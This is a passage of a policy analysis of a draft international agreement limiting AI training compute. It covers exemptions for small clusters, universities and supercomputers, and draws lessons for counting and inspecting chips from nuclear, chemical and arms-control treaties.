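A model of that size fits within the draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB. Sixteen H100s could hold it, leaving 280 GB for the text they were processing. Nine H200s, six B200s or four B300s, the largest numbers of those chips that may stay outside monitoring, could also hold it. A single Rubin chip could not, because it has only 288 GB.

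The cluster would also be fast enough to be useful. An H100 can read its memory at about 3.3 terabytes a second, so sixteen could read the whole model about 50 times a second. If the model uses all its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), one user would get at most about 50 tokens a second. Links between servers would reduce the speed, but the cluster could answer many users at once because they can share each read of the parameters. Many large models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

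A lower size limit would not solve the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its open model gpt-oss-120B, five times the Strict Threshold. The model has roughly 120 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, so it takes up about 60 GB and fits on one H100. A limit of 8 chips, or even 2, would still let people run a model that the agreement would forbid them to train.

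The draft permits this because it assumes that existing models are safe to run. This assumption has to hold for every model that developers release before the agreement takes effect. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can automate AI research, because their users could develop better algorithms through inference alone. Those algorithms would reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous successor.

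The size limit would still restrict how many copies of such a model one unmonitored site could run. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of computation on a problem, its users may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Baker and colleagues, however, think it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

If someone created a model that was dangerous when run on a small cluster, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor inference too, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips ran only approved models. They could not rely on the developer to delete the model, because training leaves many copies on different machines and no one knows how to prove that all the copies are gone. If the model had already spread and was as small as gpt-oss-120B, the size limit would have to fall below one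 H100-equivalent to cover every machine that could run it. At that level, monitoring would begin to include ordinary gaming PCs.

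## Exemptions for small users, universities and scientific supercomputers

The draft agreement lets anyone keep a small cluster outside monitored facilities, but it doesn't exempt universities or laboratories as such. Under Article V, owners of small clusters may not pool or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. A research group that meets these conditions can train any model using up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.

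Article V describes the exempt sets as having less than 16 H100-equivalents, while Article II covers clusters with more than 16. Neither covers exactly 16, the total for two standard H100 servers. Changing "less than" to "up to" in Article V would close this small gap.

Larger machines get no exemption for scientific work. Article II includes "every supercomputer" in its examples of covered clusters, but the draft doesn't define the word, and some makers use it for machines that fit on a desk.

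The draft's exceptions apply to activities rather than types of user. Under Article IV, the Coalition Technical Body may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above the Strict Threshold under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The computer used stays under monitoring. Article VIII encourages research on drugs, materials and the climate, but does not entitle researchers to unmonitored hardware.

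### Scientific supercomputers in H100-equivalents

Many of the largest scientific computers use the same kinds of chips as AI data centres. The table converts four of them and an invented university cluster, using approximate chip counts and the makers' peak 16-bit rates. Using the highest TPP instead gives almost the same result for these chips. The times assume 16-bit training at 50 percent utilisation.

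| Machine | Operator and main use | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US; open science | 63,700 Intel Max 1550 | 54,000 | 10 hours |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US; nuclear weapons simulation | 44,500 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 13 hours |
| JUPITER | Jülich Research Centre, Germany; open science | 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 23 hours |
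| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US; open science | 37,600 AMD MI250X | 14,600 | 39 hours |
| University cluster | Invented example; teaching and research | 80 Nvidia A100 | 25 | 2.5 years |

An exemption for the three civilian supercomputers alone would cover about 93,000 H100-equivalents, equal to about 5,800 clusters of the largest size the draft leaves unmonitored. Aurora could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold, in about seven months. Training software might run less efficiently on these machines than on a cluster built for AI, but even at 10 percent utilisation Aurora would reach the Strict Threshold in just over two days.

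Some supercomputers, such as Japan's Fugaku, have no GPUs. Fugaku has about 159,000 CPUs, each with a TPP of only about 216. Together they amount to roughly 2,200 H100-equivalents and could reach the Strict Threshold in about eleven days. If the annex excluded slow CPUs to keep ordinary data centres out of the regime, it would exclude Fugaku too, despite the words "every supercomputer". The annex could withhold the exclusion from machines built to run one job across thousands of processors, since a bank's servers rarely work that way.

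The university cluster is only slightly over the compute limit. Its chips are A100s, the generation before the H100. But if each has 80 GB of memory, the cluster has 6,400 GB, five times the memory limit.

A small university cluster would also be treated more harshly than the supercomputers. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues let clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if the operator can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment, but require clusters below 1,000 to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Frontier could stay at Oak Ridge, while a university machine with less than a five-hundredth of its capacity would have to leave campus. The appendix doesn't specify what happens to clusters between the two sizes.

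Moving these computers to a shared site makes sense for inspectors, who can staff a few large halls more easily than thousands of small rooms. Many researchers already use computers remotely and would hardly notice the move. It would be harder for a laboratory whose microscope or DNA sequencer sends large amounts of data to a machine next door, or for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records elsewhere. The appendix suggests that governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity at the shared site, which would help with the cost but would not solve either problem.

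### Exempting universities and public laboratories

An exemption based on ownership would be easy to write and to check. The state would submit a list of institutions, and inspectors would confirm that each exempt machine belonged to one of them and that outsiders weren't using it.

A university's ownership of a cluster shows little about how the cluster is used. States decide which bodies count as universities, so a government could found a new one or put a secret project inside an old one. A company could donate a cluster to a university and rent back most of its computing time. Users connect remotely, so an inspector who met only professors in the building would still not know who was running the jobs. Universities also employ many of the people whose research on training methods Article VIII would restrict, and exempting university clusters would give these researchers uninspected hardware.

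Negotiators could require exempt institutions to submit lists of their users and computing jobs. That would close some of these gaps, but inspectors would have to verify the lists, so the institutions would effectively be monitored despite their exemption.

### Exempting scientific and medical uses

An exemption based on use is more precise, since it would cover climate simulations and drug research without covering their owners' other work. It also needs the closest supervision, because a supercomputer can finish a weather forecast and begin training a language model on the same chips minutes later. Checking its purpose only once, when the owner applies, would be almost useless.

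The draft's carve-outs avoid this difficulty because they apply inside monitored facilities. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors can examine the training code and data under supervision, and the Coalition Technical Body can request copies of the model during training. This evidence should usually be enough to tell a model that finds tumours in scans from a general-purpose one.

A developer could still abuse the "medical technology" label by applying it to a language model trained on a large part of the internet and some medical journals. If the authorities accepted that description for a training run above the Strict Threshold, they would be approving the kind of training the agreement exists to prevent. Each carve-out should therefore state what data the developer may use and what the model may produce, such as a diagnosis from a scan.

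The draft doesn't require the United States or China to explain a veto, so either could block a rival's medical project for political reasons.

### A higher size limit for science

An exemption by size could give universities a higher limit than everyone else, perhaps 64 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would only need to confirm that the owner qualified and count the chips, without reading anyone's files. The university cluster in the table could stay on campus if the memory limit rose as well.

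At the 8-bit rate the drafters use, a cluster of 64 H100s would take six months to reach the Strict Threshold. The larger risk is that a state could combine many exempt clusters. A hundred universities with 64 H100-equivalents each would have 6,400 in total. A government that secretly used them all to train one model could reach the Strict Threshold in under two days, although slow links between the clusters would make it take longer.

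A national ceiling on exempt chips would reduce this risk, but it would have to be only 16 H100-equivalents to preserve the drafters' two-year delay even if a state combined every exempt chip. The draft's general exemption has the same weakness, since it limits the size of each cluster but not the number of clusters. A special limit for science would let each scientific cluster secretly contribute four times as much computing power.

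### Monitoring a machine where it stands

Instead of exempting a scientific supercomputer, a treaty could cover it but leave it with its owner. Inspectors would check that the chips were still there, that the operator had declared all large jobs, and that none of those jobs was an unapproved training run.

Inspections of most academic work need not be intrusive. Shared clusters usually have a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and records how long they run. An A100 running at its full 16-bit rate would need about 8,900 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a 16-bit job that used fewer A100-hours can't have exceeded the Monitored Threshold. Inspectors could use the scheduler's records to find and examine only the few larger jobs.

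A user could hide a large training run by splitting it into many short jobs, saving the model at the end of each and reloading it for the next. Inspectors would need to add up the computation used by related jobs and look for saved models passing from one user to another. An operator could also falsify the scheduler's records. A sealed power meter would help expose this, for example by showing that a cluster drew full power over a weekend recorded as idle.

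The main cost is staff. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear power plants as one precedent, and each plant has two resident government inspectors. Two inspectors would be a small expense for Frontier, but it would be absurd to pay for them to monitor a room with 80 A100s. Nuclear inspectors also rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, and similar equipment could monitor university clusters between visits.

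Challenge inspections can't replace routine visits, because the draft allows at most 20 a year in any one state. A large country might have hundreds of university clusters, and its rivals would want to save their requests for suspected secret sites.

Of the four designs, in-place monitoring is the best for supercomputers, because there are few of them and each could complete a banned run within days. For universities, the choice depends on whether inspectors can visit cheaply enough. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced the same problem with small laboratories.

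### The nuclear exemptions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system of accounts and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard safeguards terms for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. It allows exemptions based on the material's use or quantity, but states must request them.

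Paragraph 36 exempts gram quantities of nuclear material in measuring instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is mostly an isotope unsuited to weapons.

Paragraph 37 exempts material for any peaceful use, up to a total for the whole country:

- one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which here means plutonium and enriched uranium;
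- ten tonnes of natural uranium and the less depleted kinds of depleted uranium;
- twenty tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium;
- twenty tonnes of thorium.

The one-kilogram allowance counts plutonium at its full weight and uranium according to its enrichment, the share that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20 percent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. A state can therefore exempt 1.1 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, 5 kg at 20 percent or 80 kg at 5 percent. The two formulas give the same result at 20 percent, so the count doesn't jump there.

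Chip negotiators could copy several of these features. The draft does not limit the number of small clusters, a gap that a national cap on exempt chips would address. If exemptions were granted only on request, inspectors would know where the exempt chips were, whereas the draft exempts small clusters automatically, so inspectors would often not know about them. Paragraph 38 restores safeguards if a state processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material. The draft has a similar rule against pooling, but it would be hard to enforce without a register of exempt clusters.

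The size of the nuclear exemption doesn't carry over as well to chips. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A state's whole exemption is one kilogram, and that amount doesn't grow over time. But exempt chips keep performing operations, so the same sixteen H100s could complete one banned run after another.

An older nuclear exemption is more like the chip case because it limits a rate of production. The rules, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), date from the 1960s and apply to particular supplies and facilities rather than to all of a state's nuclear material. They exempt material produced in a reactor of less than 3 thermal megawatts, if the state's reactors exempted this way total no more than 6 megawatts. They also exempt plutonium from any reactor that makes no more than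 100 grams a year.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium produces about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so six megawatts running continuously would take more than three and a half years to make eight kilograms. Inspectors would have a similar margin, two years, under the draft's limit, but the nuclear rule also accounts for the possibility that a state combines all its small reactors. A national total of 6 megawatts still leaves room for useful research reactors, whereas an equivalent total for chips would leave an entire country with two servers.

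### The small quantities protocol

A country with very little nuclear material can also ask for a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures until the country exceeds the paragraph 37 limits on material or decides to build a nuclear facility.

The first version suspended too much. In June 2005, according to the IAEA, the agency's board endorsed the view that such protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system. They were in force with 76 states that year. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) records that in September 2005 the board decided to keep the protocol but make three changes:

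- states that already have a facility, or plan to build one, no longer qualify;
- states must give an initial report of their nuclear material and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility;
- the agency can carry out inspections.

According to the IAEA, over 100 states have concluded a small quantities protocol, which is meant to reduce the burden on states with little or no nuclear activity.

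A similar protocol would suit the many countries with few AI chips. The nuclear version lets states combine several reports into one a year, and a chip version could likewise replace the draft's 90-day updates with an annual report. The 2005 changes suggest that a state with an apparently empty register should still have to report what it has and admit inspectors, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had no large cluster or hadn't declared one.

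The lighter treatment would need to end at an earlier stage than it does for nuclear facilities, because a reactor takes years to build, while an owner can install chips in an existing warehouse in weeks or months. The protocol should end when someone in the country orders enough chips to form a covered cluster. The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, which would give inspectors a last chance to notice an unreported order.

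### The chemical weapons exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets laboratories handle some of the chemicals it controls most strictly. Schedule 1, its list of these chemicals, includes nerve agents and the shellfish poison saxitoxin. States may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year, and it must be able to show that the purpose justifies the amount.

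Most production has to take place in a "single small-scale facility". The annex limits the facility's equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel on its production lines may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the lines may not be set up for continuous operation. An inspector can check these limits by looking at the equipment, even when it isn't in use.

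Smaller producers have their own rules. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Facilities that make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals need the state's approval and undergo inspection. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those purposes do not have to declare their production or admit inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can allow one tonne of nerve agent, far more than an attacker would need, because inspectors and on-site instruments monitor the facility that makes it. Uninspected laboratories may produce only 100 grams each. The same principle supports keeping the unmonitored computing allowance small and letting JUPITER and Frontier operate at full size under monitoring, but it does not support exempting them.

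The Chemical Weapons Convention's single facility would be a poor model for AI chips. Few people need Schedule 1 chemicals, so allowing one site per country causes little hardship. Thousands of research groups need AI chips, and confining them all to one site would disrupt far more ordinary work. The convention's equipment limits are a more useful model. A university could keep its cluster on campus if inspectors had limited the links between servers to a speed too low for training large models, then sealed them. That would suit a group that runs existing models, but not one that simulates fluids or galaxies across many servers.

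Other chemicals have wider industrial uses, and the convention sets separate thresholds for declaring them and for inspecting the sites that handle them. The British government's guide, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2, which are a tenth of the inspection thresholds.

| Chemicals | Site must declare above | Site becomes open to routine inspection above |
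|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, specially marked | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

The draft agreement sets the threshold for both declaring and monitoring a cluster at 16 H100-equivalents. Raising the monitoring threshold tenfold, to 160, would let an owner complete a banned run in 73 days, between declarations. Lowering the declaration threshold would be safer. If owners had to register any cluster above 2 H100-equivalents, the state would know about most research clusters without monitoring them, and would more easily notice if one later grew. To protect privacy, the lower threshold should apply only to listed data-centre chips, not to gaming cards.

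The chemical schedules don't translate to chips. Chemists can rank substances by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, but an H100 in a cancer laboratory is the same product as one in a secret training cluster. A list of chip models can therefore sort hardware by speed, but it can't separate harmless uses from dangerous ones.

For Schedule 2, the Chemical Weapons Convention bases inspections on a site's activity in any of the previous three years and its plans for the next, so a plant can't escape inspection by cutting production just before a visit. A similar rule for chips would help universities, because one that no longer needed a large cluster could shrink it and leave the regime after three years. The draft instead bans any reduction, even an honest one, that takes a cluster below the limit.

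Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate chooses Schedule 3 sites at random, with weights that make some more likely to be picked. Random visits could make in-place monitoring affordable for universities, and how frequent they should be can be calculated from the drafters' assumptions. A cluster of N H100-equivalents needs about 11,700 ÷ N days to reach the Strict Threshold, which is about 470 days for 25 H100-equivalents, 117 days for 100 and 12 days for 1,000. If the gap between visits is always shorter than this, at least one visit must fall during any banned run.

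On that basis, an inspector could visit the university cluster unannounced about once a year, and a cluster of 100 about every three months. A cluster of 1,000 would need visits so frequent that continuous monitoring would be simpler. This schedule works only if the inspector would recognise a banned run in progress. But the operator might pause the run and show the inspector a physics simulation, so the cluster would still need tamper-evident records of its past jobs.

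The convention also allows for urgent medical needs. States must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but they can send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes if they give notice by the time of the transfer. The draft's 14-day notice for moving any AI chip could have a similar exception, so that a hospital could replace a failed chip the same day. The draft already allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, but it is unclear whether replacing a broken diagnostic server would qualify.

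### Weapons simulation and other military machines

El Capitan is the hardest supercomputer to place under any of these rules. The United States uses it to simulate nuclear weapons and would almost certainly not let Chinese inspectors read its programs or data. But if the agreement exempted it, China would have to trust that a computer with about 44,000 H100-equivalents never trained a banned model. China would presumably also demand an exemption for its own military computers.

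The nuclear agreements let a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military activity that the treaty doesn't forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must promise not to use the material for weapons and keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency agrees to the timing and the reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

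A chip agreement could use the same procedure to learn how many chips a military site had, but this wouldn't verify what the chips were doing, which is the main question in an agreement that limits training. Another limitation is that the nuclear procedure applies to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, whose compliance matters most under the draft agreement, don't have to put their weapons programmes under these safeguards.

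The draft doesn't exempt military sites. Article VII bases the monitoring method on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is. A secret site could have more automatic instruments, fewer foreign visitors and stricter security for those who enter. Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring, and that other states may see special treatment as unfair.

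Article VII also allows limits on the precision of a chip's arithmetic, to separate AI from other work. Such a limit would slow cheating on El Capitan considerably but would not make it impractical. Weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, but the MI300A's peak 64-bit rate is still about an eighth of its 16-bit rate. Even if inspectors could disable everything shorter than 64 bits, El Capitan could reach the Strict Threshold in about four days at 50 percent utilisation.

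Limiting the speed of links between chips would do more harm than good in scientific supercomputers. Large physics simulations, like AI training, need processors to exchange data constantly, so slow links would disable legitimate simulations as well as forbidden training.

Inspectors could instead stay outside the building. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors check vehicles leaving certain factories if the vehicles were large enough to carry a missile. A trained model is much easier to smuggle out, because one the size of gpt-oss-120B fits on a memory stick. Inspectors outside the building would therefore have to rely on measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. These might reveal a change in the machine's activity, but nobody has shown that they can reliably distinguish training from a weapons simulation when the operator is trying to disguise the training.

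If inspectors couldn't verify what El Capitan was doing, the draft's switch-off rule would require the United States to give up its main weapons-simulation computer, and that alone could keep the country out of the agreement. In the longer term, weapons laboratories could replace such machines with ones whose processors were efficient only at 64-bit arithmetic. That would be expensive, and to make a secret training run impractical, the replacement would have to be far slower at training than El Capitan.

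Mixed machines also conflict with Article V's preference for keeping AI chips apart from hardware that doesn't directly support them. The drafters cite a 1991 nuclear arms treaty that kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors wouldn't confuse the two. Each MI300A in El Capitan combines general-purpose and AI processors in a single package, so nobody can separate them. JUPITER's GH200s join both kinds of processor on one module.

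The two parts of these combined chips could stay together if the general-purpose part counted as support for the AI part. The rule would cause more trouble in a university machine room, where AI servers often share space, cooling and storage with the computers that handle email and payroll. Scher and colleagues concede that separation isn't strictly necessary and might cause more inconvenience than it prevents. A locked cage around the AI servers, with a separate power meter and sealed network connections, would give inspectors most of the benefit of separation without a second building.

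## Counting rules in weapons treaties and their use for chips

Negotiators of weapons treaties also had to decide what to count. "Tank" and "battleship" are vague words, and nobody can see from outside how many warheads a missile carries. Negotiators solved such problems with counting rules, which set how inspectors tally an item regardless of its actual state or load. Scher and colleagues cite several of these treaties as precedents for declaring and gathering equipment, and an annex on chips could also adapt those treaties' counting rules.

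### Properties that inspectors can measure

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the heavy equipment that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 battle tanks. The treaty defines a battle tank partly by its purpose, but also by figures that an inspector can check. It must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that can turn through 360 degrees. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so a state couldn't take a tank out of the count by removing them.

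A 16-tonne vehicle with the same gun is too light to be a tank, but the treaty has a separate class, with its own limit, for vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a gun of that size. Without this class, designers could have avoided all limits by building slightly lighter tanks. The draft agreement has no second class, so a cluster just below 16 H100-equivalents goes unreported. Adding a lower threshold for registration, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would fill this gap.

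Weight was harder to define for ships, because it depends on what they have on board. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited warships by tonnage. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the most obvious method was to include some fraction of the fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, but the United States objected. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), instead uses "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for war, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A navy could therefore give a ship a longer range by loading more fuel without using more of its tonnage allowance. The draft agreement similarly leaves out memory bandwidth, so a chip can read its memory faster without counting for more.

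The Washington treaty also listed, by name and tonnage, the existing battleships each country could keep. The draft could do the same for scientific machines, with an annex that names Aurora, El Capitan and Fugaku instead of covering "every supercomputer". That would include Fugaku without extending the rule to every data centre full of ordinary processors.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors couldn't see a missile's range, so the treaty had to define it. For a new ballistic missile, the range was the greatest distance that any test had reached. For a new cruise missile, it was the distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out. If the ban covered one missile, it covered all missiles of that type.

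These definitions didn't prevent a dispute about the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that the United States found that a Russian cruise missile met the range definition, so the treaty prohibited all missiles of that type and all launchers of the type used for them. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A similar dispute about a chip's speed would be easier to settle, because a laboratory trusted by both sides could measure it, whereas Russia would never have handed over a missile for a test flight.

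### What designers do near a limit

The Washington treaty limited warships other than battleships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies treated the limits as targets, and for years they built "treaty cruisers" close to both. The first American one was the Pensacola.

The treaty also limited each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons so that it wouldn't count. In 1930, the London naval treaty (the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the definition to carriers of any size and banned guns above 6.1 inches on new carriers of 10,000 tons or less.

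The London treaty still set no limit on surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

Chip makers would probably respond to a size limit in the same way. A server with four B300 chips would have 15.2 H100-equivalents of compute and 1,152 GB of memory, just below both of the draft's limits. A company could advertise it as the most powerful machine that needs no declaration. Each sale would be lawful, but a state could then equip many small secret sites with a standard product. Sellers should therefore report bulk orders of such servers, even though each one is exempt.

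The Washington negotiators partly anticipated this kind of design. They feared that someone would build a battleship with a flight deck and call it a carrier, so they limited a carrier's guns as well as its weight. The draft's memory limit works similarly, because a designer who wants to avoid monitoring has to satisfy two limits.

### A list of chip types with fixed values

A missile's owner can change the number of warheads inside it without altering its appearance. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) therefore counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. The text, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, lists 18 existing types of long-range missile, six American and twelve Soviet. The treaty also counted each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, up to 150 bombers,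 and each Soviet one as eight, up to 180.

The chip version would be a published list that gives each type of AI chip a fixed TPP and memory size. An inspector would identify the chips, look up their values and add them. The owner couldn't dispute the total by arguing about sparse arithmetic, number formats or the speed the chips achieve in practice. The CFE parties could update their similar list of tanks, aircraft and other equipment without amending the treaty, and a chip list would need that flexibility even more.

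Some chips, such as the B200, come in versions with different ratings. Under START I, if one bomber of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as carrying them, except those that inspectors could tell apart. A similar rule for chips would give every version of the B200 the highest rating, unless the slower ones had a visible difference that the owner couldn't fake. Makers could easily add one to new boards, but owners of existing boards might have to accept the higher rating.

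A fixed value can also be too low. The 2010 New START Treaty stopped assigning each missile a fixed number of warheads and instead counted the warheads mounted on it, which inspectors could check at missile and submarine bases. It kept a fixed number for each bomber but reduced it to one. Bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board in peacetime, so counting them the same way would have given a total close to zero. Fifty American bombers that had counted as 500 warheads under START I could now count as 50.

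Officials and critics drew very different conclusions about how much the new treaty would reduce warheads. The American government's summary, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, describes the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads as 30 percent lower than the previous agreement's. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* points out that the previous agreement set a range, and that a country near the bottom of that range would have to remove only about 150 warheads, or less than 9 percent. Because of the bomber rule, it might not have to remove any.

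A chip list based on TPP would undercount the H20, much as weapons treaties have undercounted bombers, because the H20 runs trained models much faster than its TPP suggests. The draft's memory limit reduces the benefit of buying H20s, but the Coalition Technical Body should still compare the listed values with what owners can do with the chips, especially when one chip model becomes unusually popular.

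### Chips slowed by software

An owner can slow a chip by limiting its power or clock speed, and can usually reverse the change in minutes. Suppose a company has 20 H100s and runs them all at 80 percent of full speed. They perform like 16 H100s, so the company might argue that their "effective" capacity is within the draft's limit.

START I allowed a party to lower the number of warheads it attributed to some missiles, but made the change hard to reverse. If a party lowered the count for a missile type by more than two warheads, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. The United States had to do this for its Minuteman III missile after any reduction. Land-based missiles of the same type but with different warhead counts couldn't share a base, since inspectors might confuse them. Each side could remove no more than 1,250 warheads from the total count this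 way at any one time.

A similar chip rule would count every chip at its full listed value, whatever its software settings, so the company with 20 H100s would have to declare them. A chip could get a lower value only if its maker had permanently disabled some of its circuits and a laboratory had confirmed that nobody could restore them. Makers already do something similar when they switch off parts of a processor to sell one design at several speeds. The modified chips would need their own entry in the list and a visible mark, and owners would have to keep them at separate sites from full-speed chips.

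The same principle covers chips that are switched off or in storage, so that nobody can lower a cluster's total by unplugging a server on the day of an inspection. START I likewise counted a missile removed from its silo as still inside unless the owner had installed another.

Several researchers want future chips to contain secure locks that limit how owners can use them. Under this rule, a lock would never lower an owner's count, so owners would have less reason to accept one. Inspectors could instead reward owners by visiting sites with working locks less often. If someone then broke a lock, the declared total would still be correct.

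### New chips before anyone has rated them

A type list is out of date as soon as a company produces a new chip. If unlisted chips counted as zero, a state could train a forbidden model on a chip it had never submitted for rating.

Under START I, a new missile type was counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it. Simulated releases of warheads during a test counted too. Most new types also had a minimum count, so that a large missile tested with few warheads would not be undercounted. The minimum was 40 percent of the weight the missile could deliver, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. A missile that could deliver 2,000 kg, with warheads of 150 kg, would count for at least five, since 800 ÷ 150 is 5.3.

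Chip area could serve the same purpose as a missile's lifting capacity does in weapons treaties. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres, or about 19.4 TPP per square millimetre. At the same density, a new chip of 400 square millimetres would provisionally count as having a TPP of about 7,800, or half an H100-equivalent. A real list would use the highest density of any listed chip, to give owners a reason to get an official rating quickly. After testing, the chip would get its measured value, but never less than 40 percent of the provisional one. This minimum would limit how much a maker could lower a chip's count by submitting it with most of its circuits disabled.

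For example, the Cerebras wafer has an area of about 46,000 square millimetres, so even at 40 percent of the H100's density it would count as nearly 23 H100-equivalents. A single wafer would have to go into a monitored facility, without anyone having to settle how much of its advertised speed depends on skipping zeros. The count might be too high, because memory takes up much of the wafer. Cerebras could appeal, but the wafer would stay under monitoring during the appeal.

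Area would be a poor measure of AI performance for chips that do little AI arithmetic, such as those that direct network traffic. The presumption should therefore apply only to new chips with circuits for multiplying matrices. To establish whether a chip has these circuits, its maker would have to show inspectors the design, or a laboratory would have to examine a sample.

Companies also need to test prototypes before they have a finished chip to rate. The CFE treaty does not count equipment that a state uses only for research and development, provided this is the state's normal practice. If a state reports unusually many exempt items in more than two annual reports in a row, the other states can demand an explanation. This exemption is too loose for chips, because almost any AI cluster could be described as research equipment. A limit of perhaps ten uncounted prototypes of each design would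 let engineers test them without giving them a useful cluster.

Negotiators must also choose when a chip begins to count. START I counted a missile from the time it first left the factory. For missiles stored in pieces, START I counted the first stage as the whole missile, while the INF Treaty counted the longest stage. In a chip, the best equivalent of that stage is the processor itself, because few factories can make one. A finished processor should therefore count as a complete chip even if it has no memory attached yet. This would fit Article VI of the draft, which starts monitoring at fabrication.

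### Boards that resemble AI chips

The CFE treaty calls an armoured vehicle a "look-alike" if it shares a troop carrier's chassis and outward appearance, has no gun of 20 mm or more, and can't transport an infantry squad. Look-alikes don't count towards the treaty's limits, but states must report them. Otherwise, a state could keep real troop carriers and describe them as something else. States don't have to report armoured ambulances, which are also exempt from the limits.

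Other treaties were stricter. The INF Treaty let the Soviet Union keep making a permitted missile with a stage that looked similar to one from a banned missile, but American inspectors could then watch the factory gates for up to 13 years. START I excluded newer long-range cruise missiles with conventional warheads only if inspectors could distinguish them from nuclear ones, and it counted the rest as nuclear.

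Computer boards are at least as easy to confuse. The plug-in H100, a gaming card and a workstation card are all flat boards under a large cooler. The name that a chip reports to the computer is weak evidence, because the owner controls the software that displays it. A look-alike rule for chips could have three parts:

- the owner of a large number of similar boards must report them, even if they are exempt;
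- inspectors may choose some of the boards and open them;
- a board that the owner refuses to open counts as the most powerful listed chip it could contain.

For the film studio with 48 gaming cards, this would mean an occasional visit in which a technician took the cooler off a few cards, which would be much less intrusive than reading the studio's files. A warehouse could be more difficult, because opening sealed boxes lowers the value of the goods. Under the INF Treaty, a closed launch canister counted as a complete missile unless the owner proved it was empty. A distributor could likewise choose between opening a few boxes and having every sealed box counted as AI chips.

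Markings do not reliably identify a processor, since a forger can sand them off and print new ones. New START required each side to exhibit new types of weapon so that the other could learn their distinguishing features. Chip makers could similarly give inspectors reference samples of each product to compare under X-ray, and inspectors could run a short speed test on any board that looked wrong.

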